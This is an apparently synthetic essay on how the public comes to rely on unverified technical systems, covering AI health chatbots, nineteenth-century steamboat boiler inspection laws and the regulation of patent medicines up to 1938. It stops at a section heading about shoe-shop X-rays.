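# How societies come to trust technical systems that nobody has verified

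## Trust, reliance and assurance: what the words mean

Most people depend every day on opaque technical systems, meaning ones whose users cannot tell, by looking or by ordinary use, whether they are safe or correct. People ride in lifts and aircraft, take medicines, let software work out their pay and, since late 2022, ask AI chatbots about their health. Some opaque systems were independently checked before the public adopted them, while others were inspected only after many people were using them. Historians, sociologists, economists and engineers have all tried to explain this difference, and they use "trust" for several things that do not always occur together in practice.

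Suppose a doctor prescribes a new tablet to a 76-year-old man whose kidneys work poorly. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so the usual dose may be too much for him. He asks a chatbot, reads that he should take half, and cuts the tablet in two.

The man is invented, but asking AI about health is common. The US health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found in March that 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In KFF's June 2026 poll, 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Acting on the answer is riskier. Naheed Ali, a Florida physician interviewed in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), advises people never to change, stop or double a medicine on AI advice without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. Tanatarova also reports an October 2026 wrongful-death suit over a Seattle woman with epilepsy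 who died after tapering off her medication. Her family alleges that ChatGPT had given dangerous and inaccurate advice.

### Four words

**Reliance** is acting in a way that goes badly if the system fails, whatever one feels about the system. The man relies on the chatbot when he swallows the half tablet, and he would rely on it just as much if he had misgivings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the philosopher Richard Holton for the point that relying on something happening only requires planning on it, which people can do even when they doubt it will happen.

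**Trust** is a favourable expectation, held without full evidence, about someone or something that could let one down. Many philosophers would not apply the word to a machine. Annette Baier's test is whether one can be betrayed, so the owner of an alarm clock merely relies on it, because a clock that fails to ring disappoints him but doesn't betray him. That narrow sense suits friendship, but the wider sense is more useful for technical systems. The narrow sense leaves no word for what a passenger expects of an aircraft, and it fits badly with system trust, the term sociologists (chiefly Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens) use for trust in the working of an impersonal arrangement such as money or medicine.

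**Verification** is checking a specific claim about a system against evidence that could have shown it false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. A company that displays ten good answers of its own choosing has not verified its system, because it could have left out the bad ones. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) is an example of verification. It tested several chatbots on many cases using real data from older patients and scored whatever they answered. The quality scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%, depending on the chatbot.

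**Assurance** is justified grounds for confidence in a system, based on verification by someone able and free to report failure. The core of this definition comes from an international engineering vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold.

"Able and free" sets two conditions, and Brundage and colleagues describe an industry in which outside testers often meet only one. Outsiders who work from public information can publish what they like, but they rarely learn under what conditions a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders who are given access by a company can see more, but they usually work under private contracts, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings.

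### How they come apart

People rely on things they distrust. KFF found that 65% of those who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool were concerned about its privacy. A lack of alternatives may partly explain this kind of behaviour. Among those who used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) discuss "as if" trust, in which people act as though they trusted a system, whatever they believe about it. Knowles and Richards doubt that the public has much choice, since AI is built into services that people can't easily refuse.

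People also sometimes rely on a source less than their trust in it would suggest. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an online survey of 297 people about where they looked for health information. Trust varied little across types of source, yet people followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The figures are rough because only 63 respondents had used chatbots this way, of whom 30 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it.

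People also distrust systems that somebody has checked, sometimes with good reason. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that scores each customer's risk of future illness and uses the score to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the scoring system. Customers would probably distrust it anyway, and Paaßen and colleagues think they could be justified, because the insurer makes more money when the scores are high. Certification is a third party's statement that a product meets a stated standard, and these customers are worried about more than that.

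Verification doesn't always produce assurance. The system may do badly on the check, as some of the chatbots did in the kidney-dosing study, or the tester may be an employee who needs permission to publish. Assurance requires verification by definition, but it can exist without trust or reliance, as with a thoroughly tested medicine that nobody wants to take.

### The question, claim by claim

Reliance on an opaque system exceeds verification when people risk something on a claim about it that has not been tested by anyone able and free to report failure.

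Verification here means checking a specific claim. "Has anyone verified AI?" is too broad to answer, as is "Do you trust teachers?" In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the sensible reply to such a question is "to do what?" One might trust a certain teacher to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. In the engineering standard, a claim concerns a defined property, under stated conditions, for a stated time. "This chatbot gives good dosing advice" is too loose to test, but "This version gives the right dose to German-speaking patients with weak kidneys who take five other medicines" can be tested. Those details matter because, in the kidney-dosing study, the quality of the answers depended on the language and fell as kidney function declined and the number of medicines rose.

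The first step in applying the test is to write out the claims that the action takes for granted. The second is to find out, for each claim, whether anyone has checked it in a way that could have shown it to be false, and whether the checker had the access to see a failure and the freedom to publish it. The man with the tablet takes several claims for granted, and the test gives different results for them.

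He assumes that the answer is accurate and, separately, that it is complete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026) examined answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini to patients' questions about cancer tablets. The answers were highly accurate but only moderately complete, and hard to read. A patient could therefore read nothing false and still miss an important warning. Illingworth (2026) found the same gap in a smaller test, described in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. The man had consulted ChatGPT and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, which put him in hospital for three weeks. Illingworth put the same question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the error, but their answers left things out.

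He may also assume that nobody has paid to influence the answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a controlled test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This assumption has therefore been tested, and the result was bad. Anyone who counts on neutral advice next to an advertisement is trusting against the evidence, which is a different problem from trusting before the evidence exists.

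If he typed in his test results, he took the risk that they would not stay private. According to KFF, some AI companies have said they won't train on conversations with their health-specific tools. An auditor could check such a statement, but the statement alone doesn't verify what the companies do. Users already seem to judge usefulness and privacy separately. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 46% of people who use chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, while 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

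The last claim is about time. He may plan to manage his medicines this way for ten years, but no study can have followed anyone for that long, because ChatGPT only opened to the public in November 2022. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, since companies keep changing the models and the software around them.

### When a signal is evidence

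Hardly anyone who uses an opaque system reads test reports. People judge the system by signals instead. A **signal** is anything observable that people treat as evidence of quality, whether or not it is. Knowles and Richards give the classic example of the white coat that identifies a doctor. A seal on a website and a fluent answer are also signals.

A signal is evidence of soundness only if sound systems show it more often than unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the size of the effect:

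P(sound | seal) = P(seal | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(seal)

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of systems are sound and that 95% of the sound ones carry a seal, but the seal is so lax that 90% of the unsound ones carry it too. Out of 1,000 systems, 760 of the 800 sound ones and 180 of the 200 unsound ones have the seal. About 81% of the 940 sealed systems are therefore sound, so seeing the seal raises the probability that a system is sound by less than one percentage point.

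If the seal is strict, so that only 10% of unsound systems carry it, then 20 unsound systems have the seal, along with the same 760 sound ones as before. About 97% of the 780 sealed systems are then sound.

| | Lax seal | Strict seal |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems with the seal | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Unsound systems with the seal | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Chance that a sealed system is sound | 81% | 97% |
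| Chance that an unsealed system is sound | 67% | 18% |

The ratio of the two rates gives the same result more quickly. Before anyone looks for a seal, the odds are 4 to 1 that a system is sound. The lax seal multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the strict seal by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the seal carried no information, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it counted against the system.

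Users of the lax seal would have trouble noticing that it is nearly worthless. Four out of five sealed systems serve them well, about the same proportion as among all systems, but it is natural to credit the seal. To learn what the seal is worth, somebody has to find the unsound systems and count how many carry it, which users can't do when the systems are opaque.

User satisfaction may also be weak evidence that a system's answers are correct, because wrong answers may not leave people noticeably less satisfied. KFF found that 92% of those who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but a slightly wrong dose may not reduce satisfaction, at least for months. Economists use the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

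### When trust without assurance is reasonable

Nobody could live by trusting only what somebody has verified. Knowles and Richards point out that the public has neither the expertise nor the capacity to assess individual AI systems, and often doesn't know when it is dealing with one. Paaßen and colleagues note that distrusting everything at once isn't feasible either. Appointing checkers helps a great deal, but then people have to trust the checkers. O'Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and holds that people need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete."

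An unverified system may also be safe. In the invented example, a person who picks a system without looking for a seal will be right four times in five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which can rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. A person can have one without the other. The man may well have taken the right dose, and a check would have changed his grounds for taking it without changing the tablet.

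General levels of trust show little about whether that trust is well placed. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill contrasts attitudes, which need not depend on evidence, with judgements, which distinguish between cases. KFF found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not, but neither figure measures the quality of the answers.

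O'Neill's kind of judgement would start with what is at stake. Under the engineering standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they should want for doing so. Someone who asks a chatbot what a "high ferritin" result means on the way to a doctor's appointment risks very little, because the doctor can correct a mistake an hour later. Altering a dose for months on its advice, with no one monitoring the effects, is far riskier. Judgement would also consider the alternatives. A person who can't afford a doctor may have to choose between a chatbot and nothing, which can make it reasonable to rely on the chatbot even though its answer is no more likely to be right.

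People who use something without checking it often assume that somebody else has checked it. This assumption is reasonable for a licensed medicine but may not be for a chatbot's advice about that medicine. They cannot find out whether the assumption is reasonable just by taking the medicine or following the advice.

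## Steam boilers, 1816–1914: mass use before inspection

Americans travelled by steamboat for three decades before federal law required boiler inspections. Robert Fulton opened the first successful commercial service on the Hudson River in 1807, and a steamboat first went down the Mississippi in 1811. In June 1816 a boiler burst on the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, killing several of the crew and scalding most of the others. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat.

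Many more followed, and people kept travelling. When Andrew Jackson went part of the way to his inauguration by steamboat in 1829, crowds came to the river to see him. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) suggests that the boat did not interest them because steamboats were already part of daily life. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts passenger travel on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) at 30.6 million miles in 1825 and 1,420 million in 1852, a 46-fold increase.

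The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848. David Denault later put the figure at 2,221 for roughly the same period (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). Even so, taking a steamboat wasn't obviously foolish. Western settlers had few other ways to travel until the railways came in the 1850s, and Langlois and colleagues think stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were considerably more dangerous.

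Passengers had little to judge a boat by except its speed and reputation, and speed was a poor signal of safety because a captain could go faster by raising the steam pressure. The *Moselle* was famous as the fastest boat on the river when it left Cincinnati in April 1838, fuller than usual because people wanted to see how fast it could go. The captain was defending its record against a rival. Several observers thought the steam pressure seemed unusually high, and one man got off. Soon afterwards all four boilers exploded. Estimates of the number killed range from 81 to more than 180.

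Passengers might also have reasoned that no owner wanted to lose a boat and no engineer wanted to die. Opponents of regulation made this argument, and the Senate Committee on Commerce disputed it in a report of March 1840. The committee said that owners ran their boats through agents, who might treat the size of the dividend as the best proof of good management. It added that insurance reduced the owners' risk "without abating that of the public", and that engineers lived with the danger for so long that they stopped noticing it.

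### How a boiler failed

A western steamboat typically had a row of up to seven boilers. Each was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. A fire burned at one end, and its hot gases passed through two large tubes, called flues, that ran through the water inside. The water carried heat away from the flues and so kept the metal strong. According to Bernhardt, the water usually stood only about an inch above the flues.

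The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. At landings the crew kept the fires burning to save time raising steam again, so water boiled away without being replaced. Once the level fell below the top of the flues, the exposed iron overheated and weakened, until it could give way at a pressure it would normally have withstood. Passengers could make this worse by crowding to one side, which tilted the boat and made water run from the higher boilers into the lower ones.

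This is why most explosions happened at or near the dock. The Senate committee cited British figures in which 19 of 23 explosions occurred while the vessel was stopping or just as the engines started.

Boilers were opaque to the engineers who operated them as well as to the passengers. The committee noted that the steam gauge often showed normal pressure, or less, just before an explosion, so an engineer who checked it had reason to think the boiler was safe. Many engineers had trained for as little as three months. They knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but not why.

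### The Franklin Institute experiments

People disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Rivermen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, and a few people blamed electricity.

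In 1830, after a boiler explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people, the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham's agents got no useful information from steamboat owners and officers, who told them it was none of the government's business. He then offered money to the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia for promoting the mechanical arts, which was already collecting evidence on boiler explosions. Historians generally regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

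A team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, carried out the experiments between 1831 and 1836. They built a large iron boiler and a smaller glass one with brass ends, in which the water was visible, and fitted both with thermometers and gauges. To test the flash theory, they injected water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam. The more water they added, the further the pressure fell. They also showed that water did not decompose into hydrogen and oxygen in a boiler. In a quarry outside the city, they gradually raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers burst, which disproved the belief that only a sudden increase was dangerous.

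The team also tested the safety equipment. French law required plugs made of an alloy that would melt and release steam if the boiler got too hot. The team found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, making the plug less reliable. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a tube that let the heat in but kept the pressure out. A second group, under Walter Johnson, measured how the strength of iron and copper changed with temperature.

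All of this was verification of claims about boilers in general, but nobody had yet checked whether the boilers on any particular boat were sound.

The findings also spread slowly. Only 500 copies of the report were printed, apart from its serial publication in the Institute's journal, and few people on the rivers knew about it. In 1840 the Senate committee was still explaining explosions partly by spray turning instantly to steam in an overheated boiler, much like the flash theory. Langlois and colleagues see 1849 as the turning point, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Institute's work. Even then, many engineers ignored such publications. In December 1850 a boy offered the engineer of the *Knoxville* a pamphlet on explosions. The engineer replied that he understood his business, and the boat blew up the same day. He had some reason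 to refuse, because the pamphlet's author was also promoting his own safety device.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Alabama passed a steamboat inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws applied only to travel within each state and had almost no effect. The Senate passed a federal bill early in 1838, but the House resisted it until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded. The bill became law that July as the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

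The US Steamboat Act of 1838 required owners to have their boilers examined every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, who could have no financial interest in making boilers or engines, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars per examination. The inspector certified whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use", and the owner posted a copy of the certificate on board for passengers to see. Under the Act, crew members whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter. In lawsuits, courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

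The Act did not say how to examine a boiler, and looking at one reveals very little. The Senate committee had heard that two iron plates of the same thickness and apparent quality could differ seven- or eightfold in strength. Only a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure, would expose such a weakness. Inspectors seldom used this test because the law did not require it.

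Inspectors also had little reason to inspect carefully. Their only income from the work was the fees that owners paid them, much as a company pays its own auditors. Some inspectors issued certificates without boarding the boat, taking the captain's word that everything was in order. The law set no punishment for this, not even dismissal. The posted certificate was therefore similar to the lax seal in the earlier example, because owners of unsound boats could get it nearly as easily as owners of sound ones.

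One of the Act's rules may even have caused explosions. It ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But the pumps had stopped too, so letting out steam lowered the water and exposed the flues sooner. The threat of lawsuits did little to make up for these faults. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger vessels. The Act required a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times the working pressure. A new boiler of standard size and quality could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165. Boats had to be able to feed water to their boilers even when stopped. Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Engineers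 and pilots needed a licence. Licensing was an early example of institutions producing trust between strangers, as the sociologist Lynne Zucker would later describe it.

Owners still paid for inspection, but they paid the customs collector, and the inspectors received a fixed salary from the Treasury. An inspector who accepted any other payment lost his post, and one who knowingly signed a false certificate faced up to six months in prison. Inspectors had to give written reasons for refusing a certificate. The owner could then appeal to a supervising inspector, but he could not try another local board until he had fixed the faults. The hydrostatic test enabled inspectors to find a failure, and the salary and penalties left them much freer to report one.

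The new inspection service could still endorse equipment that worked poorly. By 1855 the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard, which used a melting alloy to warn of overheating, on hundreds of steamboats. According to Bernhardt, it apparently worked badly. Engineers hated it, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

### Was river travel already getting safer?

In the best-known history of these laws, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke describes how Americans had assumed that enlightened self-interest would lead owners to protect the public. Mounting deaths and the efforts of scientists and engineers gradually weakened that belief, until Congress took control. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) also credits the two Acts with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths. People at the time had a similar impression. A contributor to *Scientific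 American* recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before 1852, with three explosions in a single week killing more than 200 people.

Langlois and colleagues asked whether the unregulated system had been failing. They divided each year's total in Denault's corrected list of explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew had travelled.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles |
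|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 0.080 |
| 1832 | 231 | 2 | 0.009 |
| 1837 | 552 | 12 | 0.022 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 0.024 |
| 1839 | 706 | 7 | 0.010 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 0.0079 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 0.0022 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 0.0022 |

Both stories could seem true because newspaper readers heard of about four times as many explosions in 1852 as in 1825, while the risk per mile travelled on the river was only about a tenth of what it had been. The rate had already fallen from 0.080 to 0.022 by 1837, before either Act.

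Langlois and colleagues describe a system that was "steadily increasing" in safety from the beginning, which is smoother than their own data. The 1825 rate depends on just four explosions. After a low point in 1832 the rate more than doubled, and it stayed at 0.020 or above in every year from 1833 to 1838, so Congress first acted at the end of a bad run. (The rate for 1830 looks like the worst of all, but the mileage for that year is identical to the figure for 1828, apparently by mistake.)

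The rate then more than halved between 1838 and 1839 and never returned to its old level. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from the first Act, though the Senate committee thought it had helped "in some degree". Inspectors who stayed ashore seem unlikely to have halved the number of explosions. By Hunter's account, the western steamboat engine reached its mature form at about this time, which may better explain the drop.

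To separate the 1852 Act from the longer trend, Langlois and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others fixed. Their main equation has this form:

log(explosion rate) = a + b × year + c × log(age of fleet) + d × log(people per boat) + e × (1 from 1853 onwards, otherwise 0)

The estimate for b was −0.176. Since the outcome is a logarithm, the rate is multiplied by e^−0.176, or about 0.84, each year. Explosions per mile would therefore have fallen by about 16% a year if the boats' age and load had stayed the same. The actual decline was slower because boats became more crowded, and crowding was associated with more explosions. The age of the fleet made no clear difference.

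The estimate for the 1852 Act was −1.049, which implies a rate 65% below what the other factors would predict. The estimate for deaths implies a fall of 83%, although that equation fitted the data much less well. As a check, dating the Act to 1848 or 1850 instead gave no significant effect, while dating it to 1854 or 1856 gave a significant but weaker effect than the real date.

They also projected the trend before the Act forward, to estimate what would have happened without it. Multiplied by the actual mileage, their projection gives about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with 47 in Denault's data. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. On this reading, the Act brought about an improvement some years before it would have happened anyway, and prevented deaths in the meantime.

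Other changes came at about the same time as the Act. Shortly before 1852 many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and the Patent Commissioner's report had just come out. Bernhardt cites Denault's 1993 dissertation as showing that the inspection service did not provably reduce deaths, although Denault's joint paper a year later found a large reduction. The timing suggests that the Act did reduce explosions. It took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853, and explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. They averaged about 6 a year over the next eight years, compared with about 13 over the eight years before, even though people were travelling much further.

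Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its inspectors. That is plausible, but their equation has no measure of how far the research had spread, so it can't test the idea. They also suggest that boats with fewer owners had better supervision. The share of boats with a single owner fell from 19% in 1830 to 17% in 1840 before rising to 27% in 1860, so this can't explain the earlier gains.

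Their evidence refutes the claim that river travel was becoming more and more dangerous, but it doesn't show that inspection was unnecessary. In 1817 a committee advising the city of Philadelphia recommended testing boilers under pressure, as gunmakers tested barrels, and locking one of two safety valves. Owners had 35 years to adopt these measures voluntarily. Explosions became rarer during that time, but most passengers still had no assurance that the boilers on their boats were safe.

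### Boilers on land

The 1852 Act covered only some vessels, so it did not protect people who worked beside boilers in mills and factories. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for rigid inspection enforced by law. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, a private company founded in Connecticut in 1866, was already insuring boilers against explosion and sending its own inspectors to examine them. By January 1888, according to the engineering handbook *Steam*, the company had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects.

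An insurer has a financial reason to inspect honestly that the inspectors of 1838 lacked. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a given year, an unsound one has a 1 in 50 chance, and an explosion costs the insurer $10,000. Claims would average $10 a year for a sound boiler and $200 for an unsound one. An insurer that charges $30 a year would expect to lose $170 a year on each unsound boiler it passes. The inspectors of 1838 received $5 whatever happened to the boiler afterwards, and strict ones risked losing customers.

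The insurer also sees far more boilers than any one owner does, so it can learn which defects lead to explosions. And it finds out when it has made a mistake, because a burst boiler is obvious and the claim arrives soon afterwards.

This incentive extends only to losses that the insurer has to pay. An injury costs the insurer nothing if the injured worker or passer-by has no practical way of claiming compensation. Insurance without inspection doesn't make anyone safer, and it can increase the danger by making owners less afraid of an explosion, as the Senate committee had pointed out. Owners who chose to buy inspection may also have been more careful to begin with.

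Inspectors also needed to agree on what counted as a sound boiler. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, describes how a committee of the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association pressed the federal steamboat inspectors to revise their rules as part of a campaign for uniform specifications. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a common code for designing and building boilers. An inspector could now compare a boiler with a published standard instead of relying on his own opinion. The code was legally binding only where states and cities wrote it into their laws.

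## Patent medicines and shoe-shop X-rays, 1880s–1960s: harm that buyers could not trace

When a boiler burst, everyone nearby knew what had failed, but a medicine or an X-ray can do its damage weeks or decades later, or harm only a few of the people exposed to it. Customers can therefore be satisfied with a product that has injured them.

Patent medicines were ready-made remedies with a brand name and, usually, a secret formula. Few of them had patents, because a patent would have meant publishing the recipe. Makers registered the name as a trademark instead. By the 1880s Americans were buying them for everything from tiredness to tuberculosis.

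### How secret remedies won trust

Patent medicine makers encouraged doubt about doctors and offered sufferers plenty of sympathy, according to American Heritage's *sweet extract hokum*. They printed testimonials from people who believed the product had helped them, and described symptoms so vividly that readers could start to feel them. One favourite diagnosis, "female weakness", was vague enough to cover almost anything wrong with a woman.

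Honest testimonials can be worthless as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people with a bad cough take a syrup that does nothing, and 9,000 of them recover within a month anyway. If one in a hundred of those who recover writes to thank the maker, he has 90 sincere letters to print. People who got worse would have less reason to write, and those who died could not. The maker of an effective syrup would also receive many letters, so the letters hardly help a reader tell the two syrups apart. Many remedies also contained alcohol or opium, which made people feel better for a while whatever was wrong with them.

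A brand name is better evidence of quality in some trades than in others. A firm with a valuable name loses money when customers discover that its product is bad, but with credence goods such as medicines, customers often can't tell.

Portraits made the seller seem like someone the buyer knew. Packages of Swamp-Root, a kidney remedy, showed a Dr Kilmer. Lydia Pinkham's face appeared on her Vegetable Compound for women, and the company kept inviting customers to write to Mrs Pinkham after she died in 1883. The history website Brewminate points out that people with little or no training could call themselves doctors, so the title was weak evidence of medical training.

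### What the 1906 Act required

President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on 30 June 1906. It banned adulterated and misbranded food and medicines from interstate trade and required drugs to meet standards of strength and purity. Makers had to list on the label the amount of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin or a few other specified substances. According to a historical summary quoted by ProCon, the law relied on labels rather than approval before sale.

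Under the Act, makers could still keep secret any ingredient it didn't list, and they didn't have to send the government any information before putting a drug on the market, as Points' *When the Medicine Man Comes Knocking* notes. A soothing syrup containing morphine stayed legal if the label gave the quantity.

In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels covered a medicine's contents but not claims about what it would cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed curative claims that were "false and fraudulent". Because a claim had to be fraudulent as well as false, prosecutors had to prove intent to deceive, which made it much harder to convict a maker who sincerely believed in a useless remedy. They succeeded with Eckman's Alterative, whose leaflet, according to the court report on the National History Day site, included the line "We know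 it has cured and that it has and will cure tuberculosis."

### "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act"

Shopkeepers could not analyse everything they stocked, so Congress gave them a way to avoid prosecution. The section headed "Guaranty from Manufacturer" in the FDA's *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* (1906) protected a dealer whose supplier had signed a statement that the goods were neither adulterated nor misbranded. The supplier carried the legal risk instead. Rather than sign a statement for every sale, a maker could file one general guaranty with the Department of Agriculture. The department gave him a serial number to print on his packages without first testing the product.

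Makers quickly began to use the number in advertising as well. *Coca-Cola Guaranteed Under What* (Munsey, 2004) reproduces a 1907 magazine advertisement for Coca-Cola that ends with the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drug Act, June 30th, 1906, Serial 33324". Many readers would have taken that to mean the government had approved the drink. Two years later the government accused Coca-Cola of violating the same Act and seized forty barrels and twenty kegs of its syrup.

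A maker who signed a false guaranty could be prosecuted, but only after somebody had analysed the product. Until then, a dishonest maker could get a number as easily as an honest one. This made the guaranty even laxer than the steamboat certificate of 1838, for which an inspector was supposed to look at the boiler.

The government had issued the numbers itself and later copied the scheme in the Insecticide Act of 1910, so Munsey can't be right that it stopped such advertising as soon as it found out. Officials abandoned the insecticide version on 30 June 1914, in USDA's *Amendment No. 3 to the Rules and Regulations*. Three cabinet secretaries declared the wording "misleading and deceptive" because it led the public to think the government had examined and approved the goods. They also admitted that the department had contributed to the deception by accepting guaranties and issuing numbers.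 They cancelled every number and banned the numbers from labels from 1 May 1916, with six more months for goods already packed. Dealers could still get a guaranty, but it now belonged on the invoice, where customers wouldn't see it.

The department changed the equivalent rule for food and medicines in decisions 153 and 155, which appear in the Monthly Catalog's *General information concerning food inspection decisions 153 and 155*. These decisions seem to have followed much the same timetable. If so, the government let products it had not checked carry its name for most of a decade.

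### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide worked dramatically well against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweetish industrial solvent. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the mixture was 72% diethylene glycol, with raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel for flavour.

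The company's laboratory checked how Elixir Sulfanilamide looked, tasted and smelled, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), published by the Food and Drug Administration, says that a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger, and that medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The first of 633 shipments left on 4 September. The label named no ingredient except sulfanilamide (*Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, EBSCO).

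Doctors had sensible reasons to prescribe it. A.S. Calhoun, a physician who lost six patients, wrote that he had used the medicine for years and that the new version came from a great and reputable firm. His experience was good evidence about sulfanilamide, but his patients were also relying on the solvent being safe, and nobody had tested that.

On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product had killed several people. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and warnings went out by newspaper and radio. The harm was unusually easy to trace because victims stopped passing urine, most died within one to three weeks, and several people in the same town had taken the same new medicine.

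Even so, the FDA needed nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles. In its first telegrams, Massengill asked for the product back without mentioning that it was lethal. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his five patients had died, but the inspector asked around town and found that four had. Officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children. The Scientist credits the recall with saving as many as 4,000 lives, roughly the number who would have died if the rest had killed people at the same rate.

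The FDA could seize Massengill's medicine only because it was called an "elixir". The word implied a solution in alcohol, and the medicine contained no alcohol, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the sale would have been legal. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained of having to act on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The firm's owner said he did not feel the company had any responsibility.

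The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths in Tulsa. It defined a "new drug" as one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the uses on its label (U.S. Congress, 1938). Before selling a new drug, its maker now had to send the FDA an application with full reports of its safety tests. This moved the burden of proof to the maker, since officials no longer had to wait for a false label or a death before they could act.

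The requirement had limits. The maker still ran the tests, and an application took effect after a set period unless the FDA objected. Medicines already on sale under the 1906 Act were exempt if their labels kept the same claims. Makers didn't have to show that a drug worked until 1962, when Congress amended the law after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects.

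### A live picture of one's own bones

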